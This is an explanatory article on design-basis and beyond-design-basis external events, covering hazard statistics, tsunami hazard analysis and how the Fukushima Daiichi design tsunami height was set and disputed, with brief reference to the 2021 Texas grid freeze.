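# Beyond-design-basis external events: Fukushima Daiichi, the 2021 Texas grid freeze and the safety limits of AI systems

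## What is a design basis, and what lies beyond it?

A design basis is the set of events and conditions that engineers design a system to withstand, and they use analysis to show that it will. At a nuclear power station, it includes an earthquake of a stated strength and a flood of a stated height. On an electricity grid, the nearest equivalent is the coldest weather and the highest demand that planners prepare for. A beyond-design-basis event is more severe than the events in the design basis, or of a kind the engineers did not include. The Fukushima Daiichi accident of 2011 and the Texas grid emergency of 2021 both began with such events. Developers of AI systems face a related problem when they state the conditions under which a system is safe.

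On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off the coast of Japan cut every external power line to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station, owned by Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The three reactors then running shut down automatically, and diesel generators began to power the cooling that a reactor still needs after shutdown. The tsunami arrived about forty-five minutes later. Acton and Hibbs (2012), in *Why Fukushima Was Preventable*, give its height just before landfall as 13.1 metres, compared with a design basis of 3.1 metres in the licensing documents and 5.7 metres in TEPCO's 2002 revision. The water knocked out the seawater pumps, eleven of the twelve generators in service and much of the switchgear. Over the next three days the three reactors lost cooling one by one and their fuel melted. More than 300,000 residents left the area.

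In February 2021 an Arctic cold spell hit Texas. Heating demand rose beyond the most extreme scenario that the state's grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), had planned for, while power stations and parts of the gas supply froze. ERCOT ordered load shed, which means disconnecting customers to keep demand from exceeding supply. Millions of people lost power, many for days, and the grid still came within minutes of collapse.

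### The vocabulary

Most of the terms come from nuclear engineering. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2022) defines the design basis as the range of conditions and events that designers explicitly take into account, under established criteria, so that a facility can withstand them without exceeding authorized limits. A flood that nobody analysed is therefore outside a plant's design basis, even if the plant survives it because the concrete was thicker than necessary. A facility may suffer damage and still withstand an event in this sense, as long as it stays within its authorized limits.

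The newest American definition is close to this. Rules published in March 2026 define the design-basis external hazard level as the severity of a hazard that safety-related equipment can withstand and still do its job (*Definitions*, in the eCFR, the online edition of the US federal code). A companion rule, the eCFR's *Protection against external hazards*, requires the plant's owner to protect that equipment only up to this level.

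The US Department of Energy's *Design Basis* describes the values in a design basis as "chosen for controlling parameters as reference bounds of design". Guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission allows these values to come from the regulator's own requirements, a safety analysis, or a code or standard that the plant's owner selects. Other industries draw similar boundaries. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, group the protection envelopes of nuclear plants, which constrain pressure, temperature and flow, with the operational design domains of automated vehicles, which are the roads, weather and other conditions the vehicles are intended to drive in.

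An external event is one that starts outside the system. The IAEA gives earthquakes, tornadoes, tsunamis and aircraft crashes as typical examples for nuclear facilities.

Margin is the distance between the design basis and the point at which the system fails. Fukushima Daiichi had some margin against shaking. The earthquake exceeded the seismic design basis at three of the units, but TEPCO and the Japanese regulator stated that it damaged no critical safety equipment. Acton and Hibbs caution that it seems impossible to verify this conclusively. If the statement is right, the excess shaking stayed within that margin.

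Flooding was different because it had what engineers call a cliff-edge effect, where a small increase in a hazard causes a very large increase in damage. The main buildings stood 10 metres above sea level, and the seawater intakes at 4 metres. A wave just under 10 metres would have reached the intake pumps but not the buildings. A slightly higher one would have started to flow in among the batteries and electrical panels, leaving the operators with much less to work with.

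A common-cause failure is the failure of several supposedly independent safeguards through one cause. Suppose a plant has three backup generators, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing to start when needed. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is 1 in 1,000,000. But if there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that whatever cut the main power has flooded the basement where all three stand, the chance of losing all of them rises to about 1 in 1,000, and a fourth generator in the same basement makes almost no difference. Engineers can reduce this risk by combining physical separation with diversity, which means using safeguards that differ in working principle, manufacturer or operating conditions. At Fukushima Daiichi, most of the generators relied on seawater for cooling, so the loss of the seawater pumps would have stopped them even in dry rooms.

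The general strategy against single points of failure is defence in depth: a series of protective layers, each meant to hold if the one before it fails. The IAEA distinguishes five levels:

1. Prevent abnormal operation and equipment failures.
2. Detect and control departures from normal operation before they become accidents.
3. Control accidents within the design basis.
4. Control severe accidents, and limit how far they progress.
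5. Reduce the harm from a large release of radioactive material, for instance through emergency measures off the site.

The scheme depends on the levels being independent of each other. International design requirements call for this independence only "as far as is practicable", and external events are the hardest test of it because a flood or a cold spell affects equipment on several levels at once. The main international guide to the subject, the IAEA's *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination*, covers the independence of levels in general terms but does not discuss in detail how external hazards can make them dependent.

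### Worst credible event or exceedance probability

Designers can decide how severe the design-basis event should be in two broad ways. The older way is to design for the worst event that seems credible. The *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, in the US Code of Federal Regulations, require designers to consider the most severe natural phenomena historically reported for the site and the surrounding area, and to add sufficient margin for the limited accuracy, quantity and time span of the records.

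This rule is appealing because it is concrete. Engineers can name the flood, compute its forces and check the walls against them, and a reviewer can look up the same flood. But applying the rule requires judging how far the "surrounding area" extends and how much margin is "sufficient". The first judgement can determine whether a terrible past tsunami on a distant coast is considered. The method also doesn't show how likely a worse event is. Two plants can follow it equally faithfully and end up with very different levels of protection because one has four centuries of written records nearby and the other has forty years.

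The alternative starts from an exceedance probability, which is the chance that a hazard is larger than a given size within a stated period, usually a year. The designer chooses a tolerable chance, then finds the wave height or temperature that corresponds to it. The return period is the inverse of the annual exceedance probability, so a 100-year flood has a 1 percent chance of being equalled or surpassed in any year. The eCFR's *Siting Requirements* tend toward this approach, requiring assessors to determine both the frequencies and the magnitudes of external hazards and to account for uncertainty in their data, models and methods. For earthquakes, the rules name a standard technique, probabilistic seismic hazard analysis, which estimates the annual frequency with which ground motion exceeds a given value.

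This makes the remaining risk visible and lets a regulator compare a flood at one site with a tornado at another. But somebody has to estimate the probability of events rarer than any on record, and a precise-looking return period can rest on very little data. In practice the methods mix, because a worst-event rule with a margin for short records already makes a rough allowance for probability.

Return periods mislead people in a predictable way, because a 1,000-year event sounds like something for the distant future. Let *p* be the probability of exceedance in one year. The chance of getting through that year without an exceedance is 1 − *p*. If the years are independent, the chance of getting through *n* of them is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of at least one exceedance is

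1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The same formula works for *n* independent sites in one year, or for any combination of sites and years.

| Case | *p* | *n* | Chance of at least one exceedance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-in-1,000-year event, one site, 40 years | 0.001 | 40 | 3.9% |
| 1-in-1,000-year event, 50 independent sites, one year | 0.001 | 50 | 4.9% |
| 1-in-1,000-year event, 50 independent sites, 40 years | 0.001 | 2,000 | 86% |
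| Level with a 10% chance of exceedance each winter, ten winters | 0.1 | 10 | 65% |

A 3.9 percent chance of exceedance over a plant's forty-year life may look tolerable to the owner of a single plant, but a country with fifty such plants will probably see an exceedance at at least one of them in that time. The 1-in-1,000 figure is also realistic. Acton and Hibbs cite evidence that large tsunamis inundated the region around Fukushima Daiichi about once every thousand years. As the last row shows, a grid planner who prepares for a level of cold or demand with a 10 percent chance of being exceeded each winter should expect to see it exceeded within a decade.

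The formula assumes that *p* stays constant and that the trials are independent. But *p* shifts as the climate changes, and plants on the same coast are not independent because one tsunami can hit several of them. Shared exposure makes it less likely that at least one plant has an exceedance in a given year, but more likely that several have one together, which is worse for a grid that has to keep supply and demand in balance.

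### Why something always stays outside

Both methods leave some events outside the design basis. A designer who picks the worst credible event excludes anything judged not credible, and one who picks a probability above zero accepts that chance of a more severe event. For most natural hazards, nobody can name a maximum with certainty, and each added protection takes money and effort that could reduce some other risk.

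The NRC's *Beyond design-basis accidents* describes such accidents as sequences that are possible but that designers did not fully consider because they judged them too unlikely. Liu (2025), in *Strategies for Nuclear Structures Under DEC, BDBA and Unforeseen Events*, gives numerical boundaries drawn from joint work by the American and Canadian regulators. Events with an annual frequency above 1 in 100 per reactor count as expected occurrences. Those between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 are design-basis accidents, and anything rarer is beyond the design basis. The boundaries vary for some hazards, and for tornadoes the design basis can extend to 1 in 10 million. Across 400 independent reactors running for forty years, an event with an annual frequency of exactly 1 in 100,000 per reactor would have about a 15 percent chance of happening at least once. The chance of at least one rare event of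 any kind is higher, because there are many kinds.

Designers also plan for some accidents beyond the design basis. Since 2012 the international standards have included design extension conditions, which the IAEA defines as accident conditions that lie beyond the design-basis accidents but that designers still consider, with releases kept within acceptable limits. Engineers analyse design-basis accidents conservatively, with deliberately pessimistic assumptions, but may use best estimates for design extension conditions. These conditions include both accidents that leave the fuel largely intact and accidents that melt the core. Some countries put the first group with design-basis accidents on the third level of defence, while others put it with core melts on the fourth.

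For natural hazards, a draft IAEA safety guide (2019) used "beyond design basis external event" for a hazard level above the one chosen for design. Engineers use this higher level to find out how much margin exists and where the cliff edges are. In the United States, the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposal that follows a presidential order of May 2025, would add "design basis event" and "beyond design basis event" to the agency's main list of definitions, with draft guidance on thresholds for sorting events between them.

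Designers treat the sequences furthest beyond the design basis as "practically eliminated", either because they are physically impossible or because there is high confidence that they are extremely unlikely. The IAEA itself calls the phrase misleading, since the scenario may have been eliminated only from the analysis.

Leaving an event out of the design basis is a defensible decision if the people making it know roughly how likely the event is and what would follow. It becomes a mistake when existing evidence puts the event above the agreed threshold, or when nobody revisits the decision as evidence accumulates. It also does harm when people start to treat "outside the design basis" as "will not happen". Acton and Hibbs suggest that this may have been the most important underlying cause in Japan, where many in the industry believed that a severe accident was impossible.

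### Three ways to fail after a passed analysis

Passing a safety analysis supports the claim that a system will survive an event if the event is no more severe than the design basis and all the analysis's assumptions hold. That claim can fail in three ways.

**The event exceeds the basis.** The analysis may have been entirely correct but did not apply to the event. The Fukushima tsunami, which was more than twice the revised design height, is a clear example. Whether TEPCO should have chosen a higher design height is a separate question about the choice of basis, not the calculation made from it.

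**The system fails inside its stated limits.** In this case, the claim about what the system could withstand was false. For example, owners of generating units state an ambient design temperature, the lowest outdoor temperature at which they say a unit can run. A unit rated to −15 °C might freeze at −8 °C because the calculation ignored wind, or because insulation had come loose years earlier without anyone noticing. The IAEA calls the second kind of fault a "latent weakness", an undetected degradation in some part of a safety layer.

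**An omitted dependency fails.** The analysis left out or took for granted something the system needed. A gas-fired power station can be in working order at −15 °C and still stop because the wells that supply its gas have frozen. Nuclear engineers list electricity, gas, water, compressed air, fuel and lubricants among the essential services that keep safety systems running, and each has its own supply chain.

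Real accidents often combine these. At Fukushima Daiichi the wave exceeded the design basis and then disabled generators by cutting off the seawater they needed. The two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX are harder to classify. The flight-control software, MCAS, pushed the nose down in response to a faulty reading from one sensor. This looks like a failure inside the stated limits, since the aircraft were on ordinary passenger flights, but the deeper fault was the reliance on a single sensor, which Bloomfield and Rushby say the hazard analysis had not dealt with. They attribute all failures of modern aircraft to this stage, where engineers check that the safety requirements cover every hazard, and none to the later stage, where they verify that the system meets those requirements.

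These failures need different remedies. A higher sea wall can protect against an event beyond the design basis, and a cold-weather test can reveal that a unit does not meet its own rating. Identifying the risk of a frozen gas well requires an analysis with a wider boundary.

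## How is a rare extreme estimated from a short record?

An engineer who needs the height of a 1,000-year flood almost never has a thousand years of measurements, because tide gauge and weather station records commonly go back a century or less. For some of the great tsunamis off north-eastern Japan, civil engineers counted events from 1603 onward, a record of about four centuries. To estimate anything rarer, engineers have to go beyond the data. They can add an allowance to the largest known event, fit a statistical distribution to yearly extremes, or model the physical sources of the hazard and add up what each contributes.

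### The largest known event, plus an allowance

In 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers (JSCE) turned the largest-event approach into a standard procedure for nuclear plants. The risk analyst Woody Epstein (2011), in *A Probabilistic Risk Assessment Practioner looks at the Great East Japan Earthquake*, and Sugino, Iwabuchi and Imamura (2017), in *Scenario Tsunami Source Modeling and Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Assessment Method*, describe it. In outline, the engineer does the following:

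1. List the historical tsunamis and choose the one that reached highest at the site.
2. Model the fault that caused it, and check that the simulated wave reproduces the recorded heights.
3. Shift and tilt the model fault within plausible limits, simulate each variant, and keep the highest wave.
4. Check that the result exceeds every recorded or calculated historical height at the site.

In JSCE's test cases, this allowance typically made the design tsunami a little more than twice as high as the historical one. JSCE later pointed out that reports by the IAEA and the NRC had cited the method.

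But the doubling covers only errors about the earthquake the engineer started from, not a much bigger earthquake or one on a stretch of fault with no recorded tsunami. According to a court ruling posted by Japan's education ministry, MEXT (2026), when TEPCO applied the method in 2002, it varied the position of a source closer to land than the deep-sea trench off Fukushima. It did not place the sources of the great tsunamis of 1896 and 1677 along that trench. The Science Council of Japan (2019), in *Tsunami Countermeasures at Japan's Nuclear Power Plants*, found that the reference maps accompanying the 2002 method had no source on that part of the trench. According to TEPCO's *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources* (2011), this was because no tsunami was known to have started there.

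A record with no events is weaker evidence that such events are rare than it looks. Tables in JSCE's *Methods of Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Analysis* (2011) give a mean interval of 217 years or more when a 400-year record contains no events. If such events occurred at random with a mean interval of 217 years, a 400-year record would still contain none about 16 percent of the time. Three events in 400 years are compatible with a mean interval anywhere from 68 to 292 years, a range that covers only about one standard deviation either way.

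JSCE's *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan 2016* (2016) acknowledged that the society's information about past tsunamis had been insufficient and called for probabilistic assessments alongside the older kind.

### Fitting a distribution to annual maxima

Extreme-value statistics uses more of the record than its single largest event. The analyst takes the highest water level of each year, or the lowest temperature with its sign reversed, and fits a distribution to these yearly extremes. Mathematicians showed in the first half of the twentieth century that the maximum of many independent, similar quantities, suitably rescaled, can settle into only one family of distributions. This is the generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution. The probability that a year's maximum stays at or below a level *z* is

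G(*z*) = exp{ −[1 + ξ(*z* − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ) }

wherever the expression in square brackets is positive. The location μ sets where typical annual maxima lie, and the scale σ sets how much they vary. The shape ξ controls the tail, meaning how fast the probability falls as the level rises. With a negative ξ there is a highest possible level. With a positive ξ there is no ceiling, and very large events are much less rare. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp{−exp[−(*z* − μ)/σ]}, known as the Gumbel distribution.

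Turning the formula round gives the level with an annual exceedance probability *p*:

*z* = μ + (σ/ξ) × { [−ln(1 − *p*)]^(−ξ) − 1 }

An invented harbour has 50 years of annual maximum water levels, the highest a little under 4 metres. A fit to this record gives a location μ of 2.0 metres, a scale σ of 0.4 metres and a shape ξ of 0, which put the 100-year level at 3.8 metres and the 1,000-year level at 4.8 metres. In year 51 a storm raises the water to 5.0 metres. Refitting all three parameters by the method of L-moments, which uses weighted averages of the ranked data, hardly changes the location and scale but raises the shape from 0 to about 0.13.

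| Data and fit | 100-year level | 1,000-year level |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years, ξ = 0 | 3.8 m | 4.8 m |
| 51 years, all parameters refitted (ξ ≈ 0.13) | 4.5 m | 6.5 m |
| 51 years, ξ held at 0 | 4.1 m | 5.2 m |

One observation has raised the estimated 1,000-year level from 4.8 to 6.5 metres. It has also cut the estimated return period of the storm's own level, 5.0 metres, from roughly 1,800 years to roughly 180. The 51 values are too few to show whether the first 50 years were unusually calm or the old fit was right and the harbour was unlucky. If the old fit was right, the chance of such an event within 51 years was about 3 percent.

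The last two rows use the same data and differ only in whether the analyst allows a heavier tail. That choice changes the 100-year level by 0.4 metres and the 1,000-year level by 1.3 metres. The further an estimate goes beyond the record, the more it depends on the assumed shape of the tail, where there are the fewest observations.

Analysts can respond by publishing a confidence interval instead of a single level, comparing several distributions, or pooling records from similar sites to estimate the distribution's shape from more than a few dozen values. Pooling adds less information than it would if the records were independent, though, because one storm can set the annual maximum at every gauge.

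### From earthquakes to a hazard curve

Most years bring no significant tsunami, so a list of annual maxima would consist mainly of zeros. Tsunami engineers start from the earthquakes instead. Their method, probabilistic tsunami hazard analysis, adapts the technique long used for ground shaking. It produces a hazard curve, which plots wave heights at one place against the annual probability that a tsunami exceeds them. JSCE's 2011 report, which its committee had compiled two years before the accident, sets out the calculation:

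1. Divide the sea floor into source zones. Give each a range of earthquake magnitudes and a mean interval between large earthquakes.
2. Simulate the tsunami from each combination of zone and magnitude. For shaking, engineers can use a formula based on magnitude and distance, but a tsunami depends too strongly on the shape of the seabed and coast.
3. Replace each simulated height with a spread of heights, because real waves differ from simulated ones. For eleven past tsunamis, the typical scatter was a factor of about 1.45 either way.
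4. Add the tide, which may be high or low when the wave arrives.
5. For each height *h*, multiply the annual frequency of each source by the chance that its wave exceeds *h*, and add the results.

With ν for the annual frequency of a source *k*, the last step is

λ(*h*) = Σ ν(*k*) × P(height > *h*, given source *k*)

Suppose one source produces an earthquake every 100 years on average, with a 1 percent chance that the resulting tsunami exceeds 6 metres at the site, and another produces one every 1,000 years, with a 50 percent chance. Together they give 0.0001 + 0.0005 = 0.0006 tsunamis above 6 metres a year, or about one every 1,700 years. The rarer earthquake contributes five-sixths of that rate, so leaving it out would change the estimate to one every 10,000 years.

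The calculation gives a single curve only if the engineers agree on every input. Where experts disagree, they use a logic tree. Annaka, Satake and colleagues proposed this for tsunamis in *Probabilistic tsunami hazard analysis based on logic-tree approach*, when probabilistic hazard analysis was common for earthquakes but rare for tsunamis. Each disputed question becomes a fork, and each defensible answer becomes a branch with a weight. The weights at each fork add up to 1. Each path through the tree gives one hazard curve, weighted by the product of the weights along the path. Each curve includes random variation, such as the scatter in step 3. Differences between the curves reflect ignorance that research might one day remove.

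One of the forks in JSCE's tree concerned the trench running past Fukushima. Experts disagreed about where it could produce "tsunami earthquakes", which raise a much larger wave than their shaking would suggest. The tree had three branches:

- They occur only where they have occurred before, off Sanriku to the north and off the Boso peninsula to the south.
- They can occur anywhere along the trench, but the fault slips less in the south.
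- They can occur anywhere, with slip as large as in the 1896 Sanriku earthquake.

Under the first branch, this kind of earthquake has no source off Fukushima, while under the third, the 1896 source can be directly opposite the plant. An analyst using the historical maximum has to choose one branch, but a logic tree can include all three.

The engineers then rank the weighted curves by probability at each height, so that 80 percent of the weight lies at or below the 80th-percentile curve. They can also calculate a weighted mean. A wide gap between the 5th- and 95th-percentile curves shows that the experts do not know the answer. Epstein criticised official figures for lacking this kind of information. A table from January 2011 gave Fukushima Daiichi a 0.0 percent chance of very strong shaking, at least "lower 6" on Japan's seven-point scale, within thirty years. On 11 March the estimated intensity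 there was "upper 6".

### TEPCO's 2006 paper and the curve for Yamada

TEPCO's engineers worked on this method well before the accident. At a nuclear engineering conference in Miami in July 2006, five authors from TEPCO and its subsidiary Tokyo Electric Power Services presented *Development of a Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Analysis in Japan* (Takeda, Annaka and colleagues, 2006). The glossary to the court ruling posted by MEXT calls it the "Miami paper".

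The paper starts from the premise that a tsunami may exceed the design height engineers set, because so much about tsunamis is uncertain. It uses a logic tree to calculate example hazard curves for the mean and the 5th, 16th, 50th, 84th and 95th percentiles. The curves are meant as input for calculating the risk to important coastal facilities. That calculation also requires estimates of how likely structures are to fail under a given wave, and the methods for making those estimates were still being developed.

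TEPCO later described the work as a trial analysis with an unfinished method. Epstein, relying on a former member of Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, reported that the company did not adopt the method for its plants because JSCE had not yet accepted it. Almost any design basis can be exceeded, so the admission that a tsunami could exceed the design height shows that TEPCO's engineers understood the principle, but not that they had calculated a high probability of this at Fukushima Daiichi.

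A slide shown at a 2011 American Nuclear Society meeting attributed to TEPCO's 2006 study a finding that tsunamis above 5.7 metres would occur about once in 400 years. That frequency would have been damning if it applied to Fukushima Daiichi. It is 25 times the benchmark of once in 10,000 years with which it was compared, and it implies a nearly 10 percent chance of such a tsunami over forty years.

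Epstein used the slide in a talk in South Korea in March 2012. He later published a correction saying he had been "absolutely wrong" to use it and had not verified its source. The curve on the slide was for Yamada, a town in Iwate prefecture on the Sanriku coast. Hundreds of small bays and inlets there focus incoming waves, whereas the coast at Fukushima Daiichi is much straighter. A frequency calculated for Yamada is therefore a poor guide to the frequency at the plant. JSCE's 2011 report also uses a hazard curve for Yamada as its example.

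It is unclear whether any curve published before March 2011 was for the plant itself. The abstract of the 2006 paper mentions only "an example for Japan" and names no site. JSCE's *Research for Developing Precise Tsunami Evaluation Methods* (2007) includes a case study of the long Pacific coast of north-eastern Japan. Epstein's correction identifies the source of one slide but doesn't rule out that TEPCO's engineers calculated other curves.

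### Earthquakes missing from the record

A logic tree assigns weights only to the possibilities that its developers include. For the Japan Trench, JSCE's tree used a band of magnitudes 0.3 or 0.5 wide, placed around the largest known earthquake in each zone. The largest of these was 8.5. No branch reached the magnitude 9.0 of the 2011 earthquake, so in this respect the probabilistic method had the same weakness as relying on the historical maximum.

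Sugino and colleagues, two of them researchers at Japan's nuclear regulator, later measured how much this mattered. They calculated hazard curves for a point off Fukushima where the sea is 150 metres deep, as if working on 10 March 2011. One set of source models followed the official earthquake forecasts of the time, with magnitudes tied to past events. The other allowed neighbouring segments of the plate boundary to break together in earthquakes of up to magnitude 9.6.

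| Annual exceedance frequency | Height, old source models | Height, new source models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 2 m | about 4 m |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 3 m | about 16 m |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 5 m | about 25 m |

By their reconstruction, the 2011 tsunami was 6.9 metres high at this point, before it grew in shallower water. The old models put the annual frequency of a wave that high below 1 in a million, and the new ones put it at about 1 in 1,000. The second figure is rough, since the same curve puts the 1-in-1,000 height at only 4 metres, but the difference is still very large. The old models already included the disputed possibility of tsunami earthquakes anywhere along the trench, but this was not enough to make a wave of this size look likely offshore.

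Someone could have drawn part of the new curve before the accident. To estimate how often giant earthquakes occur, Sugino and colleagues used the Gutenberg–Richter law, an empirical rule that the number of earthquakes falls by a constant factor with each step up in magnitude. They fitted it to earthquakes of magnitude 5 to 7 recorded from 1980 to February 2011 and extended the line to higher magnitudes. The resulting frequency for earthquakes like the one in 2011 came close to the official long-term estimate. But the models also used patterns of fault slip learned from the 2011 earthquake, and the decision to let so many fault segments break together depended a good deal on hindsight.

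Geological evidence can also lengthen a record, because sand carried inland by tsunamis can survive in the ground for thousands of years. By 2009 JSCE's tree included a source for the tsunami of 869, with a mean interval of about 850 years based on four events over roughly 2,500 years. Deposits show that large waves came and roughly when. They are a less reliable guide to how high the water rose at a particular site, and a site without sand may still have flooded.

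### Changing hazards and minority views

All these methods use the past as a guide to a future that may differ from it. In the invented harbour, a 20-centimetre rise in sea level would turn the 100-year level into roughly a 60-year one. An analyst can let μ change over time, or with global temperature, but must then estimate the trend from the same short record. For winter cold the correction usually goes the other way, because warming makes a given low temperature look rarer, so an analyst who overestimates the trend will leave a grid underprepared.

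Earthquake hazards change too, as strain builds up between ruptures. JSCE gives the example of a fault that breaks every 75 years on average and last broke in September 2003. A model that accounts for the date of the last rupture gives an 11 percent chance of another in the fifty years from 2004. If earthquakes came at random with the same mean interval, the chance would be 49 percent. JSCE therefore recommends calculating both a long-term average and a current hazard.

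JSCE proposed setting the weights in a logic tree mainly by surveying experts. It stated that the weights express current judgements about which answer will prove right and have no direct bearing on scientific truth. Even an accurate survey of a profession's beliefs can give little weight to the few people who are right. JSCE also left open who should count as an expert. Excluding secretaries, 11 of the 21 members on the committee's September 2005 roster worked for electricity companies.

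Suppose experts give 90 percent of the weight to a model in which floodwater reaches a plant once in a million years, and 10 percent to one in which it does so once in a thousand. The median is once in a million years, and would be the same without the 10 percent model. The mean is about once in 10,000 years, almost entirely because of that model. Using the mean is therefore the best reply to the objection that weighting hides dissent. JSCE warned that a branch with very little weight can raise the mean sharply, and advised calculating both the percentile curves and the mean.

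The reply is only partly convincing. If the minority is right, the mean still understates the danger tenfold, and a regulator whose limit is once in 10,000 years would see a borderline case instead of a clear failure. Publishing the curve for each branch would show the regulator that the whole decision depends on one disputed question. The regulator could then ask what it would cost to protect the plant in case the minority is right.

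## How was the tsunami height for Fukushima Daiichi set, and who disputed it?

Between 1966 and 2009, TEPCO raised the design tsunami height for Fukushima Daiichi from 3.1 to 6.1 metres. Over the same period, government ministries, earthquake scientists and TEPCO's own engineers calculated higher tsunami heights, some of them enough to flood the 10-metre-high ground where Units 1 to 4 stood. By 2008, the dispute was mainly about whether a tsunami earthquake could start on the part of the Japan Trench opposite the plant.

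### What the heights measure

Accounts of the accident often compare heights that measure different things. Engineers at the plant measure heights from O.P. (Onahama Peil), a reference level at the port of Onahama 0.727 metres below the mean level of Tokyo Bay. The still-water level is the sea level without a tsunami, which depends mainly on the tide. The height at the intake is the highest level the water reaches in front of the seawater pumps, including both the tide and the tsunami. In a November 2010 presentation, for example, TEPCO added a 4.4-metre tsunami to a 1.3-metre tide to get 5.7 metres.

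On land, the flood height is the level of the water surface above O.P., and the depth is the distance from that surface to the ground. Run-up is the height of the highest ground the water reaches. Moving water can climb well above its level at the shore, so run-up may be several metres more than the height at the intake.

The 2011 tsunami was 13.1 metres high just before landfall. TEPCO's *Result of the investigation on Tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station* puts the flood height at 14 to 15 metres on the seaward side of the main buildings, where the water was 4 to 5 metres deep. The Science Council of Japan puts the flood height on the south side of the site at 16 to 17 metres and the run-up there at about 18 metres.

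### From 3.1 to 6.1 metres

| Year | Height above O.P. | Method | Author | Changes at the plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 3.122 m | Highest water level at Onahama in the 1960 Chile tsunami | TEPCO, for the Unit 1 licence | None (original design) |
| 1994 | 3.5 m | Formula applied to historical tsunamis | TEPCO, at the government's request | None |
| 1998 | 4.8 m | Simulation using four ministries' earthquake model | TEPCO, at the government's request | None |
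| 2002 | 5.4–5.7 m | JSCE method | TEPCO | Raised pump motor at Unit 6, more watertight buildings, new procedures |
| 2009 | 5.4–6.1 m | JSCE method with newer seabed and tide data | TEPCO | Seals and other work on some pump motors at Units 5 and 6 |

TEPCO based its first tsunami height for Fukushima Daiichi on a single tsunami that had crossed the Pacific. In *The Fukushima accident was preventable*, Synolakis and Kânoğlu (2015) argue that the figure's three decimal places give a false sense of accuracy. The Science Council's explanation is that TEPCO used the observed level without adjusting it. Computer simulation of tsunamis was not available until about 1970, after TEPCO had started building.

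TEPCO cut a coastal bluff about 30 metres high down to 10 metres for Units 1 to 4. This made it easier to bring in equipment and pump up seawater, and it put the reactors closer to bedrock. The Science Council considers the choice reasonable for its time, given that the expected tsunami was about 3 metres and pumps can lift water by suction only about 10 metres. Synolakis and Kânoğlu argue that TEPCO had not adequately considered Japan's tsunami history. The main buildings stood almost 7 metres above the 3.1-metre design height, but the ground under the seawater pumps, at 4 metres, was less than 1 metre above it.

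In 1993 a tsunami devastated the island of Okushiri, off Hokkaido, and the government asked power companies to check their plants. TEPCO compared the tsunamis of 1611, 1677 and 1960. The 1960 tsunami, from Chile, was again the highest, at 3.5 metres with a high tide.

A bigger challenge came in 1997 from four ministries surveying the whole Pacific coast. They modelled the largest known earthquake in each seismic region along the region's full length, not just where it had happened. For the region that includes Fukushima, this was the 1677 earthquake off the Boso peninsula. The calculated tsunami reached 6.4 metres in the town with Units 1 to 4 and 6.8 metres in the town with Units 5 and 6. The ministries warned that these were rough figures from a simplified calculation, with depth data spaced 600 metres apart near the coast.

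A 2021 court ruling posted by MEXT summarises documents showing the industry's reaction. In July 1997 the Federation of Electric Power Companies, the utilities' trade body, noted that the ministries' tsunami heights were above the pump motors at Fukushima Daiichi and that the plant had no margin. If errors in the calculation doubled the height, the water would reach the motors at most nuclear sites on the Pacific side. The federation decided not to allow for such errors because it considered adding them to the largest conceivable tsunami unrealistic in engineering terms. By October it had also drafted a reply to questions about the ministries' figures, saying that the utilities' own calculations were more detailed and that the plants were sufficiently safe.

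This answer had some merit. When TEPCO ran its own simulation of the ministries' earthquake model in 1998, the highest water level was only 4.8 metres. TEPCO used 5.6 metres for its assessment, which was above the base of the emergency seawater pumps but just below their motors, and concluded that safety was unaffected. In 2000 the government asked what would happen if the tsunami were twice the calculated height. TEPCO reported that the water would reach about 10 metres and that the seawater pumps would stop at about 6.

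### The JSCE method and its missing margin

The Japan Society of Civil Engineers (JSCE) set up a tsunami subcommittee in 1999. It did so, according to its *Present State of Approaches for Ensuring Safety against Tsunami*, because seven ministries had issued a guide telling planners to consider the largest conceivable tsunami as well as the largest known one, and nuclear plants had no standard method for doing this. The subcommittee included university experts and power company staff, including some from TEPCO.

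The method came out in February 2002, and TEPCO applied it the next month. The highest result, 5.7 metres, came from a 1938 earthquake off Fukushima, relatively close to land, which the engineers modelled at magnitude 7.9. (Synolakis and Kânoğlu give the magnitude as about 7.5.) Water at that height would be 12 centimetres above the lowest pump motor at Unit 6. TEPCO planned to lengthen the motor shaft and raise the lower bearing. It told the regulator that the unit was safe in the meantime because it also had an air-cooled generator and could draw power from neighbouring units.

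The Japan Society of Civil Engineers' *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* (2002) lists errors in the earthquake model, the numerical calculation, and the seabed and coastal data, and relies on simulating variants of the earthquake to cover all three. In January 2001 the subcommittee discussed whether to multiply the result by a further safety factor. The members who had prepared the proposal suggested a factor of 1.0, which adds no margin, because the method already roughly doubled the historical heights and exceeded them in about 98 percent of cases. Somebody asked whether the subcommittee should consider a tsunami above the calculated height. The reply was that plants should think about how to cope with one, but that the subcommittee was discussing whether 1.0 gave a reasonable engineering maximum. The chair, the tsunami engineer Nobuo Shuto, proposed adopting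 1.0 for the time being and leaving room to revise it.

Nobody had revised it by 2011. Synolakis and Kânoğlu contrast the lack of a safety factor with the factor of 1.5 that standards specify for ground shaking, although they do not know whether Japan applied it, and point out that flood estimates are far less certain. At Fukushima Daiichi, the lack of a safety factor left pump motors almost level with the calculated water height. According to a note quoted in the court ruling, both were at about 5.6 metres, and experiments indicated that a motor would fail about a minute after the water reached it.

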